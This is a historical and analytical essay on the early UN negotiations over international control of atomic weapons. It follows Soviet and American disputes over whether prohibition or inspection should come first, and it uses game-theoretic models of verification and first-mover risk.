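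Gromyko went further in early 1947, when, according to the UN record of a Security Council debate, he called the majority's proposals one-sided and an attempt to secure a monopoly for one country. He added that this aim was an illusion, because no country could keep a monopoly in this field indefinitely. That argument is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the Soviet case. If the monopoly was going to end anyway, the Soviet Union could wait, and its bargaining position would improve in the meantime.

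### The hidden bomb and the Soviet answers

The main Western objection was that Gromyko's treaty provided no way to find a hidden bomb. Eberstadt's version of this objection applies even if every government is honest. He said that countries would accuse one another of cheating, and that without inspection an innocent government could not easily disprove the charge. The treaty would therefore increase suspicion, although it was meant to reduce it.

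He also reminded Gromyko that governments had renounced war in the Kellogg Pact of 1928, eleven years before the next world war began. The Soviet publicists Potyarkin and Kortunov (1986) still boasted in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament (1920s-1980s)* that the Soviet Union had been the first to join the pact.

Baruch's text of December 1946, in a translation published by the Wilson Center (1946), describes a ban as an essential part of any system of control. But he argued that a ban alone could neither ensure that atomic energy was used peacefully nor protect the countries that obeyed it from those that did not.

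Neither side could have verified the ban that Gromyko proposed. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs to hide, and his treaty gave Moscow no way to check that they had all been destroyed. Perhaps Soviet leaders trusted their spies to find out, or thought the American stockpile was too small for much of it to be hidden. They may also have assumed that Washington would never sign. That they proposed the ban anyway suggests they cared more about keeping inspectors out of the Soviet Union than about inspecting the United States.

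Gromyko first answered that countries had concluded conventions against weapons such as poison gas. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial weapons, yet all the major states had continued research and held large stocks before and during the war. Eberstadt said the Germans had refrained from using gas because they feared retaliation, not because of any treaty.

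If Eberstadt was right, gas was a poor precedent for the Soviet treaty. Fear of retaliation deters governments from using a weapon when both sides keep a stock of it. Under the treaty, nobody would have had atomic bombs to retaliate with, so a government that secretly built a few would have had little reason to fear retaliation in kind. The gas protocol had also banned only use, whereas Gromyko was asking governments to trust a ban on production and storage as well, which could be broken in secret.

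He also explained that states would punish violators within their own borders. This makes sense for a mining company that sells uranium illegally, but the government itself would most likely build a secret bomb, and it would be unlikely to prosecute its own scientists. By 31 July he was saying that people had misunderstood him. The Soviet plan also assumed that the Security Council would act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary.

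This was a real addition, but the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto any such sanctions against itself. When Evatt and others proposed a separate control agency outside the Council, Gromyko told them he could not accept it under any circumstances. The Americans wanted decisions made by a body in which they had a majority, while the Soviets wanted to keep their veto, so neither side had much reason to trust the arrangement the other proposed.

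Gromyko's last answer was that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He said that only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace. The American consultants partly agreed. According to the IAEA, the UN's later nuclear agency, they had concluded that a ban could not give complete protection even if governments also opened their peaceful atomic work to outside scrutiny. But they saw this as a reason for more control, while Gromyko wanted to rely on good relations, which were plainly getting worse in July 1946.

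I think the Soviet case was weakest here. Gromyko could explain why the Soviet Union should not have to trust the United States, but not why the United States should trust it.

### Stalin, Molotov and the inspection bodies

On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist attached to the Soviet delegation and one of Gromyko's advisers, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He warned that the Soviet position was weak because it looked like opposition to the whole idea of verification and control. He wanted the delegation to give up its "passive defense" and take a more active part in the commission. The historian David Holloway describes the letter in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

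On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway presumes this was no coincidence. He may well be right, but the evidence is the timing and the similar subject. No document directly links Stalin's answer to the letter.

If Stalin had decided on a new line, Molotov's proposals did not yet reflect it. Molotov called for a general reduction of armaments in a speech to the General Assembly the next day, with a ban on making and using atomic weapons as a "primary objective", according to the text that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home. He attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might one day have atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". His four points contained nothing about international control.

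Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, reported on 7 November that American officials and newspapers were "bombarding" the Soviet proposals for this omission. (Druzhkov was Stalin's cover name in these cables.) Molotov suggested adding a fifth point to set up permanent international control within the Security Council system. Special inspection bodies would check both the reduction of armaments and the ban on military uses of atomic energy. He reminded Stalin that earlier Soviet disarmament plans had also included permanent control commissions with inspectors.

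Stalin agreed two days later. In his reply, he asked Molotov to separate the two kinds of control (Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*). He wrote that control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that control of ordinary arms reductions should end once countries had made the cuts, because it would then no longer benefit the Soviet Union. He did not explain why permanent atomic inspection would be more to its advantage.

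He also suggested that Molotov might add the American proposal on inspection to the main Soviet proposal instead of making a separate Soviet one. They could then call the whole thing a Russian-American proposal. He left the choice to Molotov.

In late November Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, sent a revised version of the fifth point, which Stalin (1946) approved. The archive's summary describes two control commissions, a permanent one for atomic energy and a temporary one for arms reductions. Soviet diplomats were not to draw attention to the arms commission's temporary status.

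The treaty the Soviets proposed in June left each country to police itself, but by the end of November Stalin had approved permanent international inspection of the atomic ban. Molotov's stated reason for the change was American criticism, and he did not tell Stalin that a ban would be unsafe without inspection. Stalin's interest in the label also suggests that the change was meant to improve how the Soviet position looked. Holloway writes that Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and whether he would have accepted any plan is a separate question. Governments often make concessions because their position looks bad, and those concessions can still matter.

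He had not approved the American order of steps. The ban remained the first aim, and the fifth point neither required nor allowed the United States to wait for inspectors before destroying its bombs. The inspection bodies would also belong to the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov had not worked out what the inspectors could visit, how often they could go, or who would employ them. He told Stalin that if the Assembly adopted the point, Moscow would have to submit more specific proposals, which it did in June 1947.

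## Proposals to move in step, and how the talks ended

By July 1946 Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the American terms were leading the talks towards deadlock. He had been vice-president until 1945 and had supported Stimson's idea of approaching Moscow directly about the bomb. On 23 July he sent Truman a long letter about relations with the Soviet Union, in which he called atomic energy the single most important question.

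### Wallace's letter and Baruch's reply

Wallace (1946) compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only "two cards", its secrecy about its progress in atomic research and its secrecy about its uranium. The Americans were asking the Soviets to show both first, although the American hand was far stronger. According to *Wallace Again* (1946), a Greymouth Evening Star report on the letter, he counted the bombs, the bombers and a wide network of military bases in the American hand, and called the Soviet efforts "small change" by comparison.

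He was right about the order. The Authority would have surveyed the world's uranium early, and surveyors who found the Soviet mines would also have learned something about the programme those mines supplied. His comparison leaves out the scientific information that the United States would also have disclosed early, though that information was of little value. The journalist I. F. Stone had made a similar complaint in April, writing that the consultants were asking for "an immediate quid for a distant quo".

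Wallace also asked Truman to imagine the positions reversed, with only the Soviet Union having the bomb and with Soviet air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. He thought the Bikini tests and continued bomb production made the United States appear to be paying only "lip service to peace at the conference table".

Instead, he wanted a treaty that would lay down "a definite sequence of events" for establishing control. He would have dropped the fight over the veto, which he considered irrelevant, and agreed to reasonable guarantees of Soviet security even if critics called it appeasement.

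The American plan already had stages, but nobody had said what would end one and begin the next. With a definite sequence, the Soviet Union would have known what it had to do, and by when, for the United States to scrap its bombs. The United States would also have lost the freedom to decide later that conditions were not good enough.

Wallace admitted that the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up. He thought the United States should seek an agreement anyway, because it would never have more to bargain with. A government can stall under any sequence of steps, but a fixed sequence would at least have shown sooner whether the Soviet Union was stalling, because if it was, it would have missed a step that everyone could see.

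Truman seems to have taken little notice at first. In a note of 17 September, transcribed by the Truman Library (1946), he recalled that he had asked the whole cabinet for memoranda on foreign policy, but only Wallace sent a real one because everyone else agreed with the instructions he was giving Byrnes. Truman told his morning conference that he had received "a great political document" and passed it to Byrnes.

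The Department of Commerce published the letter in mid-September because it seemed likely to leak. Byrnes, then at a peace conference in Paris, called on Truman to choose between Wallace's policy and his own. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September, according to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946). The quarrel was about overall policy towards the Soviet Union, so the resignation is weak evidence of what Truman thought of the stages.

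Baruch took the criticism of his plan personally. He telephoned Eleanor Roosevelt to say that Wallace's statements about the bomb had no basis in fact. He told her he did not want a public row and thought Wallace should say he had been misinformed. Baruch and Wallace met in Baruch's office in late September and came away with different accounts of what they had agreed.

Baruch told a news conference on 2 October, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire*, that Wallace had admitted his errors and explained that he had not been fully informed. By his account, Baruch's staff and a representative of Wallace then drafted a statement to that effect, but Wallace would not sign it. Wallace had dictated a different text over the telephone on 30 September. A library catalogue lists it as Wallace and Baruch (1946), *Alternate statement proposed by Mr. Wallace over telephone to Mr. Baruch*, with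 the description "in which no errors are admitted".

Baruch released both statements, along with a memorandum to Truman that answered the letter point by point. He called Wallace's reading of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace denied getting any facts wrong and replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had "created the impasse".

Baruch and Wallace were each partly right about the order of steps. Baruch could fairly say that he wanted the treaty to govern the stages, so the United States would not have been free to act as it pleased. But he had proposed neither dates nor tests for those stages, which Wallace's definite sequence would have required.

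### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn, as Stalin and Molotov's cables had foreshadowed. On 4 December Molotov told the General Assembly that the Security Council would set up the control commissions and write their rules, subject to the usual veto, but that no permanent member could then use its veto to stop an inspection. Speaking for Britain a few days earlier, Sir Hartley Shawcross had welcomed the Soviet shift toward inspection but warned that it must not be "a mere sham".

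On 14 December the Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on reducing armaments. In it, the Assembly asked the Security Council to speed up work on a "convention or conventions" creating a system of control and inspection, which were to include the prohibition of atomic weapons. Gromyko later cited the resolution as proof that the ban was urgent. The wording was somewhat closer to the American idea, because it put the ban inside the agreements on control. But the plural "conventions" left room for two treaties, so both sides could vote for it.

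Baruch, meanwhile, was pressing the commission to approve his principles by the end of the year. The commission had decided in November to report to the Security Council by 31 December. Three members that supported him, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands, would lose their seats at the new year, which may have added to his hurry.

Gromyko had asked for time to study the draft, but Baruch wanted his agreement within three days. TIME reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had expressed displeasure at American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed an immediate showdown. On 17 December Baruch accepted a Canadian amendment that sent the draft to a working committee to align its wording with the Assembly's resolution. Ten members voted for this and Poland abstained. Gromyko said he was taking no part in the discussion.

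The commission adopted the finished report on the afternoon of 30 December, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) covered the meeting for the New York Herald Tribune in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*.

This vote cannot have taken place in the Security Council, where some accounts place it, because the Council had eleven members and the ten votes and two abstentions total twelve. The Department of Energy's *International Control* names the right body but dates the vote to 31 December, perhaps because Baruch's motion set that date as the deadline for sending the report to the Council.

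The report ran to 85 pages, and Kihss wrote that its political recommendations differed only slightly from the text Baruch had introduced on 5 December. That text survives in a Russian version that Gromyko sent to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The original English wording has since been translated twice, but the argument is clear enough.

Baruch opposed a separate ban because nuclear fuel and bombs need the same mines and plants until a late stage. He argued that a single system therefore had to support peaceful use, remove bombs from national arsenals, and protect countries that kept the rules.

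The treaty was to contain the whole programme from the start, including a plan for a gradual and conditional transition, so each country would know the order of steps before it signed. The transition was to go as fast as security and equality for all allowed, and the commission would decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin.

This was more definite than Baruch's June speech and closer to what Wallace had wanted. The treaty would have named the stages, and an international body, instead of Washington, would have decided when to move from one to the next. But it left the content of the stages for later, and the Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered in that body.

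The report also called for swift and certain penalties for violators, and said that no permanent member could use the veto to protect itself. Gromyko spent much of his speech on the veto clause, which he said contradicted the UN Charter and should be removed. He accepted that control and inspection bodies should take their own decisions by majority "in appropriate cases", which confirmed what Molotov had said earlier in the month. The two sides now agreed that nobody should be able to veto an inspection, but disagreed about vetoing sanctions.

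The veto clause would probably have achieved little. Kihss noted that under the same report a grave violation might give other states the right of self-defence, which they could exercise without a vote in the Council. And if the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, no majority could have punished it without risking a major war. TIME similarly argued that a nation willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse the punishment too.

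Writing that day, Kihss called the veto on punishments "the only major item of divergence" between the two sides. It must have looked that way, but Gromyko ended the same speech by asking for an item-by-item review of the American proposals and for immediate work on a ban along the lines of his June treaty. The Department of Energy attributes his abstention to the lack of a ban. This objection, about the order of steps, remained after the argument over the veto had faded.

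Baruch left the post on 4 January 1947. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But under Baruch's December text, control would take effect only when the countries whose participation was necessary had signed and ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union was plainly one of them. Ten governments had agreed on the terms, but the Soviet Union, whose mines and laboratories worried them most, had not.

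### The Soviet control proposals of June 1947

Gromyko returned to the order of steps on 14 February 1947, when the Security Council discussed the report (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He said that nobody had really objected to a ban, only to having one before the American system was complete, and that "eight months have been lost" as a result. Because a full system of control would take a long time to work out even if the talks went smoothly, he wanted to conclude the ban at once and keep working on inspection, which he thought would then be easier to agree on.

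He was right that control would take time, but this was also the strongest reason for American caution.

In June 1947 the Soviet government gave the commission a proposal on the basic rules for international control. It included inspection of atomic plants, a large change from the treaty it had proposed the previous summer, under which each state would have policed itself. But the Soviet government still wanted prohibition to come first. In a speech to the General Assembly that autumn, the Soviet Union (1947) described inspection as a "fundamental measure" that would follow the prohibition of the weapon.

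The largest remaining difference was over whether the international agency should own the dangerous plants. The Soviet speaker objected that the agency would follow the wishes of its majority, whose members "can hardly be relied upon to be kindly disposed towards the Soviet Union". An agency that owned the plants could decide whether a country got an atomic power station, and on what terms it received the electricity. Under the Soviet proposals, countries would have kept their plants and let inspectors in.

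He accused the Americans of stressing inspection until the Soviets accepted it, and then suddenly deciding that ownership mattered more. The accusation is weak, because the consultants had already rejected relying on inspection alone in March 1946. They thought it would need very many inspectors, that good scientists would not want to do police work, and that the inspectors would constantly clash with governments. Baruch had talked a good deal about inspection since then, but international management had been in the plan from the beginning.

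Agency ownership would also have made the inspectors' job easier, because any plant the agency didn't own would have been a violation in itself. If countries had been allowed to own plants, inspectors would have had to measure what went in and what came out, and show that some of the output had gone to a bomb project.

The two sides were just as far apart on where inspectors could go. The Soviet speaker said control should be "real, strong and effective", but he wanted to limit the agency to its task and stop it prying into other parts of the economy. This was reasonable, but it would have kept inspectors out of most of the places where someone might hide a laboratory. Inspectors who visit only declared atomic plants have no good way of finding an undeclared one.

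In support he quoted British atomic scientists, among them Rudolf Peierls and Marcus Oliphant, who opposed ownership by the agency and wanted safeguards to stop inspection from becoming "an elaborate system of espionage". Atomic scientists in Britain had also approved the consultants' report in 1946, so he was probably quoting them selectively. But the passages show that some British scientists shared these Soviet concerns.

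The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foundation, had already proposed a compromise on ownership in a draft treaty published on 17 June 1946, three days after Baruch's speech. National commissions would have run the plants in their own countries, under an international commission that could inspect the plants and allocate raw materials. The draft kept the veto. It came out too late to influence American policy. It would have eased the disputes over ownership and punishment, but not the dispute over the order of steps, because its stages were much the same as those in the official plan.

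The Soviet speaker complained about that order too. He said the Americans wanted to control mining immediately but refused to control every stage at once, "from the extraction of the raw material to the delivery of the finished products". The last stages were the most dangerous, and the United States thought it had a monopoly on them, so other countries would have come under control while the United States stayed outside it.

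As a description of the consultants' plan, this was exaggerated, because American mines would have come under control at the same time as Soviet ones. But it was right about the plants. The consultants' technical reason for starting with raw materials explains why the survey had to begin early, but not why inspectors could not have entered Oak Ridge and Hanford in the same month. Inspectors would have learned how the plants worked, and the United States was not ready to give away its industrial know-how.

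### The offer to bring both treaties into force together

The commission made no further progress the following year. The majority rejected the Soviet rules as an inadequate basis for control, and the Soviet Union rejected international ownership. The commission sent its third report to the Security Council on 26 May 1948.

When the Council took it up in June, Gromyko still argued that prohibition had to come first (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). He accepted inspection of plants, but only as a supplementary measure subordinate to the ban. He argued that governments had to decide what they were controlling before they set up an organisation to control it, so there was no sense in discussing inspection until they had prohibited the weapon.

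This is a sound argument for writing the ban first, but it doesn't show that the ban must take effect first. A treaty can state its purpose in the opening article and still postpone the destruction of weapons to a later one.

Gromyko also answered the main Western objection to a ban, that it would not by itself stop a country from secretly making bombs. He said the same objection applied to any treaty, yet governments still signed treaties. That is true, but governments do not usually destroy their most powerful weapon because of a treaty. The American objection was about how much a country would lose if another broke the agreement, and Gromyko's comparison with ordinary treaties did not address that.

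The Soviet position changed a few months later, in the autumn of 1948. Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, told the General Assembly that his delegation had never claimed that a ban on atomic weapons was enough. He said it wanted control over all stages of production to begin simultaneously and, to help reach agreement, would now accept that the ban should begin at the same time.

The compromise, usually called simultaneity, meant that prohibition and control would take effect together. On paper, this was a real Soviet concession. In June Gromyko had wanted the ban settled first, but now the United States would not have to accept one until a control treaty was also ready. Critics could no longer accuse Moscow of wanting American disarmament first and talks on inspection afterwards.

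The trouble was in what "take effect" meant. Suppose that two treaties, one on prohibition and one on control, had come into force on 1 January 1950, with the three-month limit for destroying stocks that Gromyko was still citing in June 1948:

1. On the first day, making or keeping atomic bombs would have become illegal. The control agency would also have come into existence, with powers but probably no trained inspectors.
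2. By the end of March, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs. It could have done so with its own staff, at a few sites it already controlled.
3. By then the agency might have hired some people and visited a few plants. It could not have surveyed the uranium of the Soviet Union, let alone the world. The American consultants had expected the whole transition to take years.
4. From April until inspection worked properly, the United States would have had no bombs and no reliable way of knowing whether anyone else was building them.

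The fourth step would have left the Americans in much the same position as Gromyko's first treaty. They would have been somewhat better off, because the Soviet Union would have had a legal duty to admit inspectors and everyone would have seen a refusal. But the Americans would have learned of a refusal only after destroying their bombs.

"Take effect" could instead mean that control must be working. The ban would then have had to wait several years for the inspectors, and the United States would have kept its bombs in the meantime. This was the sequence the United States wanted and the Soviet Union had been rejecting since 1946. Both sides could therefore agree on the word "simultaneity" while still disagreeing about which of them should be at risk in the interval.

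A common starting date could not solve this, because inspection would take much longer than disarmament. Negotiators would have had to divide inspection into stages and match each stage with a step of disarmament. For example, the United States might have stopped making bombs when inspectors entered the main plants on both sides, and destroyed part of its stock when they finished surveying a given region. Wallace's definite sequence would probably have needed something like this. Such a schedule would have been difficult to negotiate, particularly for a government with so few bombs to divide up, but each side would have received something before it had to do more.

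Even a good schedule would have needed an agreed test for each step, so the two governments had to agree on what counted as control before they could settle when it should start. This revived their disputes over ownership and inspection. Under the Soviet proposals, a uranium plant would have been under control once inspectors could visit it, whereas the Americans would have required the agency to own and manage it. On the day the treaties came into force, the governments would have disagreed about whether the same plant met the condition.

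The Western governments kept to the majority plan. They held that the ban belonged in the same treaty as the safeguards and that inspecting nationally owned plants was not enough. Canada proposed a resolution endorsing the commission's findings. Vyshinsky called both the resolution and the plan unacceptable, saying they still made the elimination of the bomb depend on a series of difficult and slow conditions. He also repeated Gromyko's charge that the agency would be an international trust under American domination. The Assembly adopted the resolution in November 1948, with the Soviet Union and its allies voting against it.

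### The end of the commission

The Department of Energy regards the Baruch Plan as dead by early 1947 and the debate after that as token. This is a fair judgment of the plan, which the Soviets never came close to accepting, but a little harsh on the debate, since both Soviet concessions on control came later. Still, neither concession led to serious bargaining over a timetable, and the American stockpile kept growing during the talks.

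The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, two years and eight months after its first reactor started up. Both countries now had bombs to destroy, so prohibiting the bomb first would no longer have disarmed the United States alone. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952 and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which was also to cover conventional weapons.

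## Why the side that moves first is exposed

While the commission existed, the United States scrapped no bombs under an agreement and the Soviet Union admitted no inspectors. Each government waited for the other to act, because the first to act would have been worse off if the other had not followed. How much worse off would have depended largely on whether it could undo what it had done.

### Steps a government can and cannot take back

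A halt in bomb production is the easiest step to reverse. The plants and their staff stay in place, and the country loses only the bombs it would have made during the halt. According to official figures, the American stockpile grew by four bombs between 1946 and 1947, so a year's halt early in the talks would have sacrificed very little. The stockpile grew by 37 the following year, when the same halt would have been a much larger sacrifice.

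American officials considered halting bomb production. On 4 October 1946 Richard Tolman, who had chaired the panel of wartime scientists on releasing atomic secrets, sent a classified analysis of a halt to John Hancock, one of Baruch's associates. He argued that if the United States made a show of stopping and later started again, this would have "a serious adverse effect on international relations", according to *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012). Although the factories could easily have restarted, doing so would have been diplomatically awkward. A halt was therefore a bigger concession than it looked, but the Soviet Union also had some reason to think it would last.

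Groves and Bush suggested leaving new material unassembled, and thought the effect on the world "might be salutary" if the United States did it soon. Reversing that step would have required only some preparation time. Scrapping finished bombs would have taken longer to reverse, though the material, the designs and the trained people would all have survived. Handing over the metal and the plants would have added more time. Even then, the United States could have resumed making bombs, because Oak Ridge and Hanford were on American soil. The consultants counted on this, writing in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a breakdown would leave time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities".

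A country that gives up its bombs and needs a year to rebuild them could lose a war during that year, and having them again afterwards would not undo the defeat. American officials who worried about the Soviet divisions in Europe could therefore accept that disarmament was reversible and still think it too dangerous to go first.

Disclosure cannot be reversed. The Americans had already learned this from the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project that the government published in August 1945. Groves supported publication, partly to mark out what people could safely discuss, and thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem at Hanford, where by-products of the reaction had "poisoned" the reactors by absorbing neutrons.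 Groves cut the passage from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed what was missing, so the cut may have drawn attention to the information.

Technical knowledge helps a rival by ruling out methods that don't work, settling parts of the design, and letting the rival work on several stages at once. How much time this saves depends on the rival's pace. Acheson (1946) wrote in the covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the first American disclosures would not appreciably shorten a slow programme, but the Soviet programme turned out to be fast.

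The Soviet Union would have disclosed mostly locations. A government can move a laboratory, but moving a reactor is nearly impossible, and a uranium deposit stays where it is. Information about a programme's progress goes out of date within months, whereas a map of its mines and plants stays useful to a bomber crew for many years.

Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have taken an irreversible step early, while the United States would have taken a partly reversible one at the end. The United States would also have disclosed information along the way that it could not take back, and the consultants warned that releasing information too cautiously might prevent the Authority "from ever coming to life". But they expected the American position to depend increasingly on "material things", which the country would keep until late in the process.

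### The hidden veto

Zaidi and Dafoe's "hidden U.S. veto" follows from this difference. A country that loses little by leaving an agreement partway through does not need a written right to block it. The United States might even have gained by withdrawing after the survey of Soviet uranium, since it would still have had its bombs and would also have had a map of the Soviet mines.

Baruch campaigned against the formal veto to stop the Soviet Union from blocking punishments in the Security Council, but his own government would still have been able to end the whole arrangement by withdrawing. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn too, but it could not have taken back the secrets it had already disclosed.

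A hidden veto matters even if nobody uses it. At each stage, the country that can leave with little loss can ask for better terms before it continues, and the country that has already disclosed its secrets has little left to bargain with. Even if the American government did not intend to do this, Soviet officials could see that a later president might make such demands.

Zaidi and Dafoe apply the idea of a hidden veto only to the United States, but Gromyko's proposed sequence would have given the Soviet Union one too, since Moscow could have stalled on inspection once the American bombs were gone. Changing the order of steps only changes which side can easily back out.

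Both governments would have had reasons not to leave a treaty. Tolman's warning about restarting production applies even more strongly to abandoning a treaty, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that American policymakers badly wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame if the talks failed. But a government that wants to leave can usually find a violation to cite as justification.

### Why inspection can endanger the country that accepts it

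The Soviet fear of inspection went beyond losing a bargaining card. Inspectors might have shown the United States what to attack.

Some prominent Americans favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, including, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed in his book *If Russia Strikes* that the United States bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The government never adopted such a policy, as the public was tired of war and officials were confident of their lead. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible information about the Soviet programme's progress might have rallied support for war. If so, American ignorance of the programme was protecting the Soviet Union from attack, and admitting inspectors would have removed that protection.

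Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory on this problem. They model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches it and can respond by attacking or by arming as well. The two can make a deal in which the watched state stays unarmed and gets better terms on whatever they are disputing. Cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

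The right-hand side is what the watched state can expect to gain by cheating. A secret programme costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period. If it succeeds, the state gains G compared with being caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the state can expect to lose. S is the most the other side could offer it for complying. The state loses S if its programme succeeds and becomes known, or if monitors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded, which they do with probability τ. The factor δ, which is less than 1, makes future gains and losses count for less than present ones.

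More intrusive inspection raises τ, so the inequality sets a minimum amount of inspection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. But inspectors also see things that would help their own side in a war. Past a certain point, the watching state would do better to use that information than to keep the deal, and this sets a maximum, the security requirement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of inspection will satisfy both governments. In an extension in their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman get much the same result when both states can arm.

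If inspection revealed nothing of military value, there would be no maximum on it, and some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could keep adding inspectors. Distrust alone therefore doesn't explain why a deal fails. More inspection can make up for distrust, but it may be dangerous to the side being inspected because of what it reveals about that side's military.

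Coe and Vaynman's most vivid evidence comes from Iraq in the 1990s. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, but was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The office that hid his weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in some of the palaces that inspectors needed to search. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams, and that captured tapes record Iraqi officials discussing the danger. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors at these sites, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

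A country may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspection because its stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level" that was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The United States was in a similar position in 1946, because inspectors would have discovered how few bombs it had to back up its diplomacy.

Governments can exaggerate these risks, which makes the theory hard to test. Soviet leaders in the 1980s concluded that their own military opposed inspection more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect the country's strength. They then agreed to inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Officials who dislike inspectors for other reasons will usually cite security, and a historian reading their papers may not be able to tell whether the concern was real.

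In 1946, though, the conflict between the two requirements was probably severe. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the limit is zero. Inspections are also riskier for a closed country, because inspectors come across more of its secrets. The American plan combined a limit of zero with a search for uranium across the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow to threaten its existence.

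A neutral monitor could in principle solve the problem by reporting only whether a country was complying. The Atomic Development Authority might have done this, but Coe and Vaynman add that both sides have to trust such a body to keep everything else it learns secret. Skobeltsyn, the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, expected any international organisation to be "in reality, probably… American".

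Inspection would have been less dangerous for the Soviet Union after American disarmament than before it, because a list of Soviet plants is most useful to a country that could attack them with atomic bombs. This is a better argument for prohibition first than most of those Gromyko made. But it does not address the risk to the United States, which would have needed inspection most after giving up its bombs.

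### A worked example

Two governments can both want an agreement and still reject every possible order for its steps. As an invented example, suppose full agreement is worth 6 to each side and no agreement is worth 0.

When control comes first, the follower opens up before the leader disarms. If the leader then doesn't disarm, the follower has exposed its secrets for nothing and loses 4. If the follower thinks the leader will disarm with probability p, it expects to gain 6p and lose 4(1 − p). It accepts only if 6p is larger than 4(1 − p), so p must be above 0.4.

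Under prohibition first, the leader disarms and then waits for the follower to allow inspection. If the follower does, the leader gains 6. If the follower refuses, the leader loses 10, because it has given up its main weapon and cannot tell what the other side is building. Let q be the leader's estimate of the probability that the follower will allow inspection. The leader can expect to gain from disarming first only if 6q exceeds 10(1 − q), which requires q to be above 0.625.

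Suppose the follower puts the leader's chance of performing at 0.3, and the leader puts the follower's at 0.5. Control first is worth 1.8 − 2.8 = −1 to the follower, so it refuses. Prohibition first is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to the leader, so it refuses too. They end up with nothing, although each would gain 6 if both performed.

Smaller steps can help. Suppose the two sides divide their obligations so that neither ever has more than half of its possible loss at risk. If p and q are now the chances that the whole exchange goes through, the thresholds fall considerably:

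| Order | Who performs first | Loss if the other side stops | Confidence needed | Loss with half at risk | Confidence needed then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control first | The follower | 4 | Above 0.40 | 2 | Above 0.25 |
| Prohibition first | The leader | 10 | Above 0.625 | 5 | Above about 0.45 |

The same two governments, with estimates of 0.3 and 0.5, would now accept either order.

The thresholds fall because the possible loss has halved while the possible gain is still a full agreement worth 6. If half an agreement were worth 3 on its own, the follower would risk 2 to gain 3 at each step, and its threshold would return to 0.4. Small steps would still be useful, because by the second one the follower would have seen the leader keep its word once, having risked only half as much.

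Control first requires less confidence in this example only because the leader's loss is larger than the follower's. A Soviet official who thought inspection would lead to an attack might have put the follower's loss at 12, which would make the follower's threshold about 0.67. The two sides in 1946 disagreed about the size of these losses as well as about each other's intentions.

The estimates can change for reasons outside the talks. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leaders, can make arms control possible. A government that had expected deception becomes less certain of it, and may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intrusive inspection. In the example, p or q would rise with no change in the treaty.

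### Why disclosure is hard to halve

The United States could have scrapped four of its nine bombs, or stopped production at one plant before the other. The Soviet Union would have found it much harder to disclose only half of its secrets.

The first difficulty is choosing which half of the territory to survey first. If the Soviet Union picked the regions, it could pick empty ones, and the United States would learn almost nothing about Soviet good faith. If the United States or the Authority picked them, they would start with the most promising places, and the first half of the survey might reveal most of what mattered.

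A small programme also has few sites. The Soviet Union had one working reactor at the end of 1946, and an expert who spent a day there could have learned a good deal about how far the rest of the programme had got. There was no obvious way to limit how much such a visit would reveal.

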